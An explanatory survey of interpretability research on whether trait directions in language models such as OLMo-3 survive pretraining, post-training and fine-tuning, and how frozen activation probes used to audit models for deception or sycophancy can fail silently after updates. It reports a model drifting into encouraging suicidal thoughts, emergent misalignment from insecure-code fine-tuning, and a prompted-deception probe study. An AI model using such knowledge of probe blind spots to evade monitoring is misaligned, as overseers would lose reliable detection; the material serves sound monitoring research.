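# How stable a language model's character representations are across pretraining, post-training and fine-tuning

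## What a model's character is made of, and the stages that train it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers turn these networks into assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, by training them further on conversations. The assistants have something like a character, in that they describe themselves consistently, are polite, and vary in how readily they flatter the user. Part of this character corresponds to patterns in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. Researchers can measure these patterns and strengthen or weaken them to make a model more or less sycophantic.

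Each such measurement applies to one version of a model. Developers train models in stages and then update them, and users train them again for their own purposes. A pattern that marks sycophancy in one version may or may not mark it in the next. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether an analysis of an early model applies to later models trained from it depends on whether such patterns persist. Their persistence also matters for safety work already under way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how Anthropic audits its models before release with probes, simple classifiers that detect a property such as deception from the model's activations.

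### The residual stream, and concepts as directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module carries information from one token to another, and a second module, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither module replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer ℓ is

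h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has added its part. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) It follows that the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have written. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the total into a probability for every possible next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the residual stream to a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by addition. What a layer writes stays there unless another layer deletes it, so researchers can examine the stream at an intermediate layer and find information that the model has computed but not yet expressed in its output.

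In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the stream holds 4,096 numbers per token and runs through 32 layers. Those numbers form a vector h in a space of 4,096 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept can correspond to a fixed direction φ in that space. The projection φᵀh (multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results) then measures how strongly the concept is present. Suppose φ has length one and stands for hostility. Adding 5φ to the stream raises the projection by exactly five and, if the hypothesis holds for this concept, makes the reply more hostile. Researchers call this steering. It makes sense that networks would store concepts as directions, because later layers multiply the stream by matrices, and each such multiplication computes many projections at once.

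A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two directions drawn at random have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in magnitude, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to encode many more features than they have dimensions. This causes some crosstalk, because a projection onto one feature's direction also picks up a little of other features.

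Researchers disagree about how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates a weak version, in which some concepts are linear, from a strong version, in which all are. The success of probes and steering supports the weak version. Against the strong version, Barez and colleagues list features that interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. They also warn that although researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, other structures may also contribute to how the model represents refusal. The same caution applies to character traits. A finding that "the sycophancy direction" survived training would show that one way of steering sycophancy survived, but not necessarily the model's whole representation of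 it.

### From base model to assistant

OLMo-3 is a good example because its developers publish the data and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the following training stages for the 7B Instruct model, which answers without writing out its reasoning first.

| Stage | Data | What the training rewards |
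|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | Predicting the next token |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering | Predicting the next token |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens, including many long documents | Predicting the next token |
| SFT with written-out reasoning | 2.27 million examples | Imitating the example answers |
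| SFT with direct answers | 2.15 million examples | Imitating the example answers |
| DPO | 260,000 prompts with paired answers | Favouring the better answer of each pair |
| RLVR | 172,000 prompts | Scoring well with an automatic grader |

The first three rows produce the base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Its training data already includes assistant-related text, because the web pages run up to late 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, and the developers added instructions and reasoning traces to the midtraining data to prepare the model for later stages. So if a researcher finds something Assistant-like in this base model, it could come from that text as well as from fiction and human conversation.

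Post-training is all the training that follows the base model, and it begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example dialogues. Very little of that data is about the model itself. The larger reasoning mix contains 290 prompts about the model's identity among 2.27 million examples, though the developers also filtered out answers that mentioned other companies' models. Most of the character that SFT teaches presumably comes from how the other answers are written.

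Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using the model from before this stage as the baseline. For many of the pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. For other pairs, a GPT model judged the answers. Choosing answers by model size doesn't use kindness or honesty as a criterion, so any effect on character comes from the differences between the stronger and weaker models' answers.

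The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a group of answers to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and training makes an answer more likely in proportion to its advantage,

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G),

that is, its score minus the group's average. For mathematics the grader compares the result with a known solution, and for code it runs tests. The name is a little misleading in OLMo-3's case, because about 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts are general chat, where another language model grades the answer. Here judgments of tone can enter. The developers also dropped a penalty, common in earlier recipes, that holds the model close to its starting point during this stage. The chat data had its own oddities: real users' conversations contained so much role-play that the team capped any single fictional character at ten appearances.

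These training stages change behaviour unevenly. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat answers, the 7B Instruct model scored 21.8 after SFT, 43.3 after DPO and 40.9 after RLVR. Its score on the MATH benchmark rose at both later stages, from 65.1 to 79.6 to 87.3.

Researchers who compare stages usually take four checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), for instance, lists the OLMo-3-7B chain as base, Instruct-SFT, DPO and final Instruct. This list omits a round of SFT on written-out reasoning. The developers started the direct-answer SFT from the model that round produced, because this improved the results. Two rounds of fine-tuning therefore separate the base model from the Instruct-SFT checkpoint, and we can't tell which round caused a difference between them by comparing those two checkpoints alone.

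Other developers use other methods. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mentions reinforcement learning from a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) and training against a written specification of the desired behaviour. After release, anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model further, often with LoRA, a method that reduces the compute needed by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. This later fine-tuning can alter character unintentionally. For example, models that learned to write insecure code have gone on to express a wish to harm people.

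### Persona, trait and Assistant

Marks and colleagues compare a base model to an author, because predicting the next line of a story or a forum argument requires modeling the people in it, including their aims and ways of talking. They call these simulated characters personas. "The Assistant" is the persona whose lines the model writes in the assistant's turns of a dialogue, and they distinguish it from "AI assistants", the complete systems that people use. Their persona selection model is the hypothesis that a model learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines the Assistant.

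Other researchers define these terms differently. Lu and colleagues also call the Assistant a default persona, and they study 275 roles (gamer, oracle, hive) separately from 240 traits (methodical, calm, flippant). Moskvoretskii and colleagues call Evil, Sycophantic, Impolite and Humorous personas, though these look more like traits than characters. They write that "persona" has no precise definition and that people use it interchangeably with traits, roles and characters, so they settle for "a behavioral disposition". The persona vectors they trace are directions for such dispositions.

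Here, "persona" means any character or disposition that a model can express, "trait" means a single quality such as sycophancy, and "Assistant" means the default character. A trait's representation could stay stable while the character changes. For example, the direction that represents sycophancy could stay exactly the same throughout post-training while the Assistant moved along it and became much more sycophantic.

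### Direction, feature and circuit

A direction is only a vector in a model's activation space. For example, subtracting a model's average activation on polite replies from its average on rude ones gives a direction, whether or not the model uses it.

Calling something a "feature" is a stronger claim. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how that concept appears in the model's behaviour. Researchers use the word more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to linear directions, entries of a learned dictionary and components of a circuit. The dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries, or latents, from a large set. A reported "toxic persona feature" is usually a latent of this kind.

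A circuit is a set of model components, such as attention heads, MLPs or features, and the connections that carry information between them. The standard example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads together let the model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. To describe a circuit for sycophancy, researchers would have to show which components detect that the user holds an opinion, how those components write to the sycophancy direction, and which later components turn that signal into agreement.

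Hardly anyone has traced the circuits behind a model's character, and "character circuitry" in this literature mostly means directions and features. One technical reason is that, as Barez and colleagues note, most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one specific token, whereas character shows over a whole reply or conversation. This gap limits what a stability result can establish. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which offers a framework for what continued training does to features, distinguishes how a layer encodes a feature from how later computations read it. Training could leave a direction in place but change everything that writes to it or reads from it, and a study that looked only at the direction would still report stability.

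### What training can do to a representation

A model's persona can also change without training. Lu and colleagues ran a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress. Over successive turns, the model's activations moved away from the Assistant end of a direction they had measured, and eventually the model encouraged suicidal thoughts. They call this persona drift. The model's position along the direction changed during the conversation, but its weights and the direction itself stayed the same. Training changes the weights, so it can also change the direction. Persona drift therefore doesn't show whether the direction is stable across pretraining, post-training and fine-tuning.

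Training can leave a representation where it was, move it, or break it up. If the representation persists, activations in the new model still project more strongly onto the old direction as the trait increases, and steering along that direction still produces the trait. Anyone who monitors the model through its activations can then keep using a probe built on the earlier version. The probe's threshold may still need adjustment, because ordinary harmless text can score higher or lower than before, which would make a fixed threshold trigger too often or too rarely.

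If the representation moves, the new model still has a direction for the trait, but it is a different one. Elhage and colleagues give an extreme example in a thought experiment. In their idealised transformer no axis of the residual stream is special, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Every probe fitted before the rotation would then read along the wrong direction. Real training starts from the existing weights and has no reason to rotate everything at once, but the example proves that unchanged behaviour doesn't guarantee that an old probe still works. Fresh labelled examples are enough to fit a new probe, but it is harder to notice that one is needed, because the old probe still produces scores, and a low score could mean either that the trait is absent or that the probe no longer detects it.

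Fragmentation, where no single direction tracks the whole trait any longer, is the worst case for a monitor. Suppose one direction used to track sycophancy in general, but after fine-tuning the model represents flattery about a user's writing separately from agreement with a user's false beliefs. A probe that detects only the flattery would still pass tests made of flattery but miss the agreement with false beliefs, and fitting one new direction might not fix this. Fragmentation is also easy to report by mistake, because a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary often divides one latent into several narrower ones (feature splitting), and this can happen even when the model has not changed.

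## How to test whether a representation has stayed, moved or split

Suppose a researcher has found a direction for sycophancy in one checkpoint of a model and wants to know what became of it in a later one. They could find the direction again in the later checkpoint and measure the angle between the two. They could steer the later checkpoint with the old direction, or use it as a probe there. If the old probe fails, they could fit a new one. They could also learn a single dictionary of features for both checkpoints, without choosing a trait beforehand. These five tests measure different things, so their results can disagree even for the same pair of checkpoints.

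### The angle between the old direction and the new

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is uᵀv / (‖u‖‖v‖). Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.3 between the persona vectors from the earliest usable checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B and those from the end of pretraining. This is about nineteen times the typical cosine between random directions in this model (1/64, or 0.016), so the old and new directions are clearly related, although they are 73 degrees apart.

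Chance is a lenient baseline, though, because two checkpoints of one network share a history, so even directions unrelated to character will resemble their earlier versions. It is better to compare against control directions from the same checkpoints. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four base models with reasoning models trained from them on a stronger model's outputs. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. The paper also tested 38 control directions, built the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and most had rotated by similar amounts. The rotation therefore doesn't show that training altered the representation of harm in particular.

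The cosine also depends on the coordinates. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) extends Elhage and colleagues' rotation example to any invertible matrix. Unlike a rotation, a matrix that stretches some axes more than others changes the angles between activations. When Cain applied such a matrix to a small image classifier and adjusted the next layer's weights to compensate, the cosines between activations changed by 0.13 on average, but the predictions stayed the same.

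This matters for language models because a few coordinates of the residual stream take very large values and dominate the raw cosine. In one of the models that Tsatsos studied, the raw cosine between the old and new safety directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts went into the calculation. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model gave a steady value of about 0.82. A more thorough correction, called whitening, also accounts for correlations between coordinates. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) gives the whitened cosine as

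cos_w(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, with a small constant added to its diagonal so that the inverse exists. This formula gives less weight to directions along which activations vary widely anyway. Each checkpoint has its own Σ, so anyone comparing two checkpoints has to choose one for both.

The examples used to compute the directions can also differ. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compute each persona vector from text that the checkpoint generates. Early and late checkpoints generate different text, so a low cosine similarity between their vectors could come partly from the text. Tsatsos avoided this by giving both models the same prompts.

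Some measures don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), for example, compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. It equals 1 for identical arrangements even if one model's whole activation space has rotated, so a CKA of 1 doesn't guarantee that an old probe still works. CKA also describes a layer's activations as a whole, and a single trait may be a very small part of them.

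### What a cosine of 0.3 is worth

Adding a steering vector of length 10 whose cosine with the target direction is 0.3 moves the activations by 3 along that direction and by about 9.5 at right angles to it, because √(1 − 0.3²) is about 0.95.

To see what the same cosine means for a probe, suppose that the activations for sycophantic and ordinary replies form two round clouds. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the centres are 3 apart. Now score the replies along an old direction at an angle θ to the line between the centres. The distance between the average scores shrinks to 3 cos θ, while the spread of the scores stays at 1 because the clouds are round. If you draw one sycophantic reply and one ordinary reply at random, the difference between their scores has a mean of 3 cos θ and a standard deviation of √2. The probability that the sycophantic reply scores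 higher, which is the AUC, is therefore

AUC = Φ(3 cos θ / √2),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column of the table gives the share of sycophantic replies that the probe would catch with a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary ones, which is Φ(3 cos θ − 2.33).

| Cosine | Angle | Share of a steering vector's length along the target | AUC as a probe | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
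|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 100% | 0.98 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 80% | 0.96 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 50% | 0.86 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 73° | 30% | 0.74 | 8% |
| 0.016 (chance) | 89° | 1.6% | 0.51 | 1% |

This monitor has an AUC of 0.74 but would miss 92 of every 100 sycophantic replies. When steering, we can compensate for the imperfect alignment by making the vector 3.3 times as long, which moves the activations as far along the target direction as a perfectly aligned vector would. Lengthening a probe's direction doesn't help, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor. An early persona vector that steers a later model may therefore still fail to monitor it.

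### Steering a later model with an earlier vector

Pushing harder has side effects, because the part of the vector at right angles to the target grows as well. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as an equal push in two different models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖,

where v is the persona vector, μ is the average length of the activations at that layer in the model they are steering, and c is a fixed fraction. The scale of the residual stream changes substantially over pretraining, so without μ the same vector could overwhelm one checkpoint and barely affect another.

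Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare steering directions at strengths that change the model's next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. Otherwise, one direction could appear to steer better only because it disturbs the model more.

A large push to the activations in almost any direction can change behaviour, so steering experiments also need control vectors. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a study of how post-training affects models' judgments, compared each steering direction with 100 controls. Fifty were random directions within the 20 dimensions along which the activations varied most, and fifty were differences in activations between random halves of the same class of texts. These controls are a stricter test than random directions in the full space, because activations hardly vary along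 most of those.

If an old vector passes these controls, it still affects the later layers, but the model may use something else when nobody is steering it. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested whether models could recall which task a prompt had assigned to which name. In the final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, steering corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random vector of the same length corrected 21. The effect was specific to the chosen direction, but they conclude that it doesn't show that the unmodified model uses that direction.

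Steering can also fail for several reasons. The direction may have moved, the steering may have been too weak, or post-training may have changed how later layers respond to a direction that hasn't moved. Telling these apart would require tracing part of the circuit.

### Uneven noise in real activations

Real activations don't form round clouds. They vary far more along some directions than others, and the separation that a probe w achieves is

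d′ = wᵀΔμ / √(wᵀΣw),

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is now the covariance within each class. The angle between the old and new directions no longer determines the AUC. Take the cosine of 0.8 again, where the old direction has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to the target. If the activations don't vary at all along that component, the probe loses nothing, and its AUC stays at 0.98. If they vary three times as much there as along the target, and independently of it, the AUC falls to 0.81. The table's figure of 0.96 lies between these cases.

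Tsatsos found something close to the favourable case. If the clouds were round, the 30 to 35 degree rotations would have left the old probes with 82% to 86% of the separation available in the reasoning models. The probes kept 88% to 98%, and their AUC stayed within 0.011 of its value on the base models. One explanation is that part of the rotation was in directions the probes ignore. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from four model families, and the chat models trained from the same bases showed no consistent advantage of this kind.

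Uneven noise can also make a direction a poor probe on the very model it came from. Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models, using directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

A very large λ gives the plain difference between class averages, which is how researchers usually build persona vectors. A smaller λ corrects for the noise. The best corrected directions reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. For truthfulness, the direction that worked best as a probe steered the models 21% to 64% as strongly as the plain difference at the same level of side effects. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the plain difference.

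A persona vector may be a mediocre probe even before any further training. An AUC of 0.7 on a later model is therefore little evidence about stability unless we also know the vector's AUC on the earlier model.

Reading can also hold up better than steering, so steering is not always the easier test to pass. Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between the three models, which come from different developers, by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUC, while the transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. Steering kept the smaller share in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of the steering loss may come from errors in the maps, and these are separate models rather than checkpoints of one.

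### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers train a probe on the earlier model, freeze it and apply it to the later one. Before training, they usually standardise the activations by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Studies differ in which averages they use for the later model. Tsatsos kept the base model's averages, while Laubrock used each checkpoint's own, which cancels any overall shift, so only the direction is tested. The shift matters for a monitor with a fixed threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found false-positive rates off target even where refitting barely changed the AUC.

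A frozen probe can also succeed because it detects particular words in the prompt, which stay the same however the model changes. Tsatsos checked for this with a classifier given only the text. On prompts where alarming words appeared in both safe and unsafe requests, the classifier's AUC was 0.73, while the base models' probes reached 0.88 to 0.93. On a second set of prompts, the classifier scored 0.64 and the weakest probe only 0.67, so that probe's success there is poor evidence that the model has a stable representation of harm.

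If the frozen probe fails, the next step is to fit a new probe on labelled examples from the later model. If the new probe succeeds, the information is still present but has moved. Duan (2026) gives this interpretation in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, after finding that refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that frozen probes had lost.

If the new probe fails as well, the information may be gone. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested several methods for making an image classifier forget one class of images. A fresh probe recovered the class with 98.2% accuracy from the original classifier, but with only 46.0% after a method called SCRUB. The result was close to that for a comparison network retrained without the class, so 46.0% is roughly the accuracy to expect here after complete forgetting. A probe can do better than guessing by using features that the network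 learned for other purposes, so a refit that beats guessing doesn't prove that the original representation survived.

Even if a new probe fails completely, that only suggests the information is lost. The information could be at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or the probe may have been trained on too few examples. To avoid missing information at another layer, *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fits a probe after every layer and reports the best score.

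Many results are mixed. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed OLMo-3-7B through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a frozen probe for the name-and-task pairings fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The gap shows that the frozen probe suits the later checkpoints less well. But Ravulapalli and Chadha caution against concluding that about half of the loss was movement and half was erasure, because some of the refitted probes' decline could come from the limits of a linear probe rather than from lost information.

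A refitted probe may also learn a different property from the original. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the model hasn't changed. A prompt gives Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit (0 or 1) and instructs it to deceive rivals but not allies. Jayabahu trained probes to detect the true bit using only conversations with allies, where the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same. He or she trained one probe on a reference version of the prompt and kept it frozen, and refitted another to a differently worded prompt. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies. When both were tested on the same conversations with rivals, the frozen probe had an AUC of 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080, as if the refitted probe had learned to detect the prescribed answer instead of the truth.

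Anyone who refitted the probe for each version of a model could have mistaken this for a large internal change. The frozen probe's training data contained the same ambiguity, but that probe happened to generalise in the intended way. Training on examples that separate the trait from behaviours that resemble it fixes the problem. For sycophancy, that means including replies that agree with a user who is right, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting agreement.

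Duan also repaired stale probes without using labels. Duan ran the same prompts through both versions of the model, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the frozen probes to the mapped activations. This restored the probes' performance, but it failed when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations. It is better evidence of movement than an ordinary refit, because a map fitted without labels can't learn a different feature that happens to predict them.

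### Comparing shared dictionaries

Probes and steering vectors can only test traits chosen in advance. A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together, can also reveal unexpected changes. Each latent has one activation for a given input but a separate direction in each model. If both directions have substantial length, researchers count the latent as shared. If one has a length near zero, they count the latent as specific to the other model. However, the training objective can make a shared feature look specific to one model.

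A shared latent can have quite different directions in the two models. If the sycophancy direction has only rotated, a frozen probe might fail, but the crosscoder would ideally still find one shared latent, because the same inputs activate it in both models. Comparing the latent's two directions would reveal the rotation. The crosscoder wouldn't show whether later layers still use the feature in the same way.

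A simpler method is to train a sparse autoencoder on the base model and apply it to the chat model. Tsatsos cites a test by Kissane and colleagues, who replaced a layer's activations in a chat version of Mistral-7B with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The base model's autoencoder scored 98.85% on a standard measure of how much next-word prediction survives, and one trained on the chat model scored 99.01%. With Gemma v1 2B, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Even the high score is weak evidence about character, because it is an average over ordinary text and could stay near 99% even if the autoencoder missed every feature specific to the Assistant.

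### What counts as fragmentation

A trait's direction has split only if the directions that replace it vary independently. To test for this, a researcher needs examples of different behaviors that show the trait, such as flattery and agreement with false beliefs for sycophancy. They could fit a direction to each behavior and test it on the other. If each direction tracked both behaviors in the earlier model but not in the later one, and no single new direction tracks both, the representation has split.

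Testing whether a representation has split requires measuring the earlier model too, because the concept may never have had a single direction. Laubrock trained probes to tell AI-written from human-written German text. In several Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on newspaper articles tended to rate human-written chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones. Someone who tested only a fine-tuned model might mistake this for an effect of fine-tuning.

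A persona vector can also turn without splitting if the mix of examples used to compute it changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues distinguish three facets of sycophancy: validating the user's emotions, avoiding direct criticism of a problematic view, and accepting a false or doubtful premise. If a later checkpoint produces more examples of accepted premises, the average sycophancy direction will turn towards that facet even if the direction of each facet does not change.

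Two directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, since changing one may still affect the other in later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter criterion, which counts two directions as independent if removing either from the activations barely changes how strongly the model represents the other.

A split shows up as a latent in the earlier model's dictionary that matches a combination of latents in the later model's dictionary, but no single one. A researcher could check whether a weighted sum of the later latents predicts the earlier latent's activation much better than any one of them does. Feature splitting can produce the same pattern in a model that hasn't changed, so as a control the researcher needs to train two dictionaries on the same model and count how often the pattern appears. The later latents must also activate separately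 in ordinary text, because latents that always activate together are better understood as one feature stored in several dictionary entries.

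## Trait directions traced through the training of OLMo-3 and Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran two of these tests, the angle and steering, over nearly the whole training of one model. They used 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from 4 billion tokens to the finished base model at 6.1 trillion, plus the SFT, DPO and final Instruct models. At each checkpoint they looked for directions for the traits evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. They conclude that the directions form within the first 0.22% of pretraining and that post-training never erases them. The evidence for early formation is good for three of the four traits. The claim about post-training is harder to assess, because steering is the only evidence for it and some of the effects are very small.

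### Persona vectors for a model that can't chat

The method comes from work on chat models. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers start from a plain-language description of a trait, generate one group of answers that show it and a contrasting group, and take the difference between the two groups' mean activations. An early base model only continues text and can't follow an instruction to be evil as a chat model can, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues turned the instructions into stories for it to continue.

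Each prompt describes a character called Alex. In one version Alex is set on causing harm, and in the contrasting version he has a strong ethical compass. The prompt then breaks off partway through a sentence about, say, Alex finding a neighbour's wallet full of cash, and the model finishes it. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 unfinished sentences make up the extraction set for each trait, and the model writes ten continuations of up to 64 tokens per prompt. GPT-4.1-mini scores the continuations from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. Only coherent continuations that clearly express the intended persona count. The persona vector at a given layer is then

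v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | opposite),

where the averages run over the tokens that the model wrote and leave out the prompt.

To test a vector, they give the model 20 new unfinished sentences with no description of Alex, and add c · μ · v/‖v‖ to the activations at each token of the answer, where μ is again the average length of the activations in the model being steered. For most traits c is 0.5, so the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. Steering this strong makes the text worse. Answers from the final base model under the standard evil vector averaged 56 out of 100 for coherence. They report the effect as the rise in the average trait score compared with unsteered answers.

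They tested whether any vector of this size would have the same effect, using random directions and vectors built from the same continuations with shuffled labels, with three random seeds at each of five checkpoints. Both kinds of control vector had effects near zero, and the real vectors' effects were three to ten times larger. Shuffled labels are the more demanding control because those vectors come from the same text as the real ones. The real vectors therefore carry something specific to the trait, at least in the checkpoint they came from.

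The size of an effect is less certain than its existence. Steering the final base model with its own evil vector raised the score by 11.2 points in one run and 16.5 in another, in what looks like the same test. In the first run, the standard deviation across answers was 26.5, more than twice the mean. On a scale that starts at zero, this suggests that most answers hardly changed while a minority became very evil. Differences of about five points between checkpoints probably don't mean much.

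### When each trait appears

At 4.2 billion tokens, the model's writing was too incoherent to yield a vector for any trait. At 8.4 billion, some continuations were coherent but didn't express the evil or humorous character in the prompt. The first usable vectors came at 12.6 billion tokens, which the paper gives as 0.22% of pretraining. At that point, the evil vector raised the evil score by 9.7 points, the sycophancy vector raised the sycophancy score by 12.1, and the impoliteness vector raised the impoliteness score by 16.9.

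A little later, at 21 billion tokens, the trait is already recognisable in the steered text. In one test sentence, Alex is dealing with business competitors. Without steering, the model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could, while with the evil vector it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them.

After this point the traits developed differently. The impoliteness vector had a statistically significant effect at every later pretraining checkpoint, and the evil vector at all but the first of these. The sycophancy vector's effect was significant only at some checkpoints until 126 billion tokens. It reached 42.5 points at 415 billion, fell to 13.6 at 3 trillion, rose to 36.2 after midtraining and ended at 16.2. Nothing in the training schedule obviously explains these swings. Humour first yielded a vector at 21 billion tokens, but its effect became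 consistently significant only at 3 trillion, about halfway through, and never exceeded 9 points before post-training.

The humour direction may form earlier and be stronger than these results suggest. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered it with c at 0.3 instead of 0.5, and at a different layer. Their method also can't find a humour direction until the model writes something funny, which is hard to do. Any trait's direction could exist before the model writes well enough to extract it, so the first three directions formed by 0.22% at the latest.

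Trait directions that already work after 12.6 billion tokens can't have come from the instruction data in midtraining, which starts almost 6 trillion tokens later. Testing only the finished base model couldn't rule out that source. Ordinary text about cruel, flattering and rude people seems to be enough to produce these directions.

### How far the vectors turn during pretraining

The earliest and final persona vectors have a cosine of about 0.3, which is compatible with neighbouring checkpoints having very similar vectors. If a vector turns a little at each step, always in a new direction, and its cosine with the previous vector is always r, then its cosine with the starting vector after n steps is rⁿ. There are 14 steps between the first usable checkpoint and the last, and 0.92¹⁴ is about 0.31. Someone who compared only neighbouring checkpoints would therefore find a cosine of 0.92 every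 time and could easily miss that the vector had turned by more than 70 degrees in total. In OLMo-3, the turning was uneven, and most of it happened early.

The evil text also changed in character. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted it by four motives for harm from the psychologist Roy Baumeister's classification: as a means to an end, in response to a wounded ego, in the name of an ideal, and for pleasure (sadism). The second and third motives were rare throughout. Sadism became more common early in pretraining, when the vector's direction changed most. In the sycophantic text, avoidance of direct criticism declined steadily.

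They interpret this as refinement of the persona. But the growing share of sadistic text could also have changed the direction of the average vector, even if the direction for each motive stayed the same. Computing the vectors at every checkpoint from one fixed set of texts would distinguish between the two explanations. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because the human check of GPT-4.1's labels included only six cases of sadism, though GPT-4.1 labelled all six correctly.

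For evil, the researchers also extracted vectors from the final base model in two other ways, using short dialogues in which Alex speaks next and stories in the third person. These vectors all had cosines below 0.5 with the standard one. Different ways of prompting the same checkpoint for evil text therefore give directions almost as far apart as those from the start and end of pretraining, which had a cosine of 0.3. Random error in the extraction doesn't explain this, because when the researchers kept the prompts and replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a different judge, the two versions of each vector had cosines of 0.93 or more.

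All of these vectors raise the evil score, even on kinds of text they did not come from. On dialogue prompts, the vector from stories raised it by 25.5 points and the vector from dialogues by 18.8. The phrase "the evil direction" is therefore misleading even for a single checkpoint, because several well-separated directions make this model write evil text.

### SFT, DPO and RLVR

Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered each post-trained model separately with a vector extracted from that model and with the vector from the final base model. The table gives the rise in trait score for both.

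| Trait | Vector from | Base | SFT | DPO | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Same model | 16.5 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Evil | Base model | 16.5 | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Sycophantic | Same model | 16.2 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Sycophantic | Base model | 16.2 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Impolite | Same model | 38.1 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Impolite | Base model | 38.1 | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
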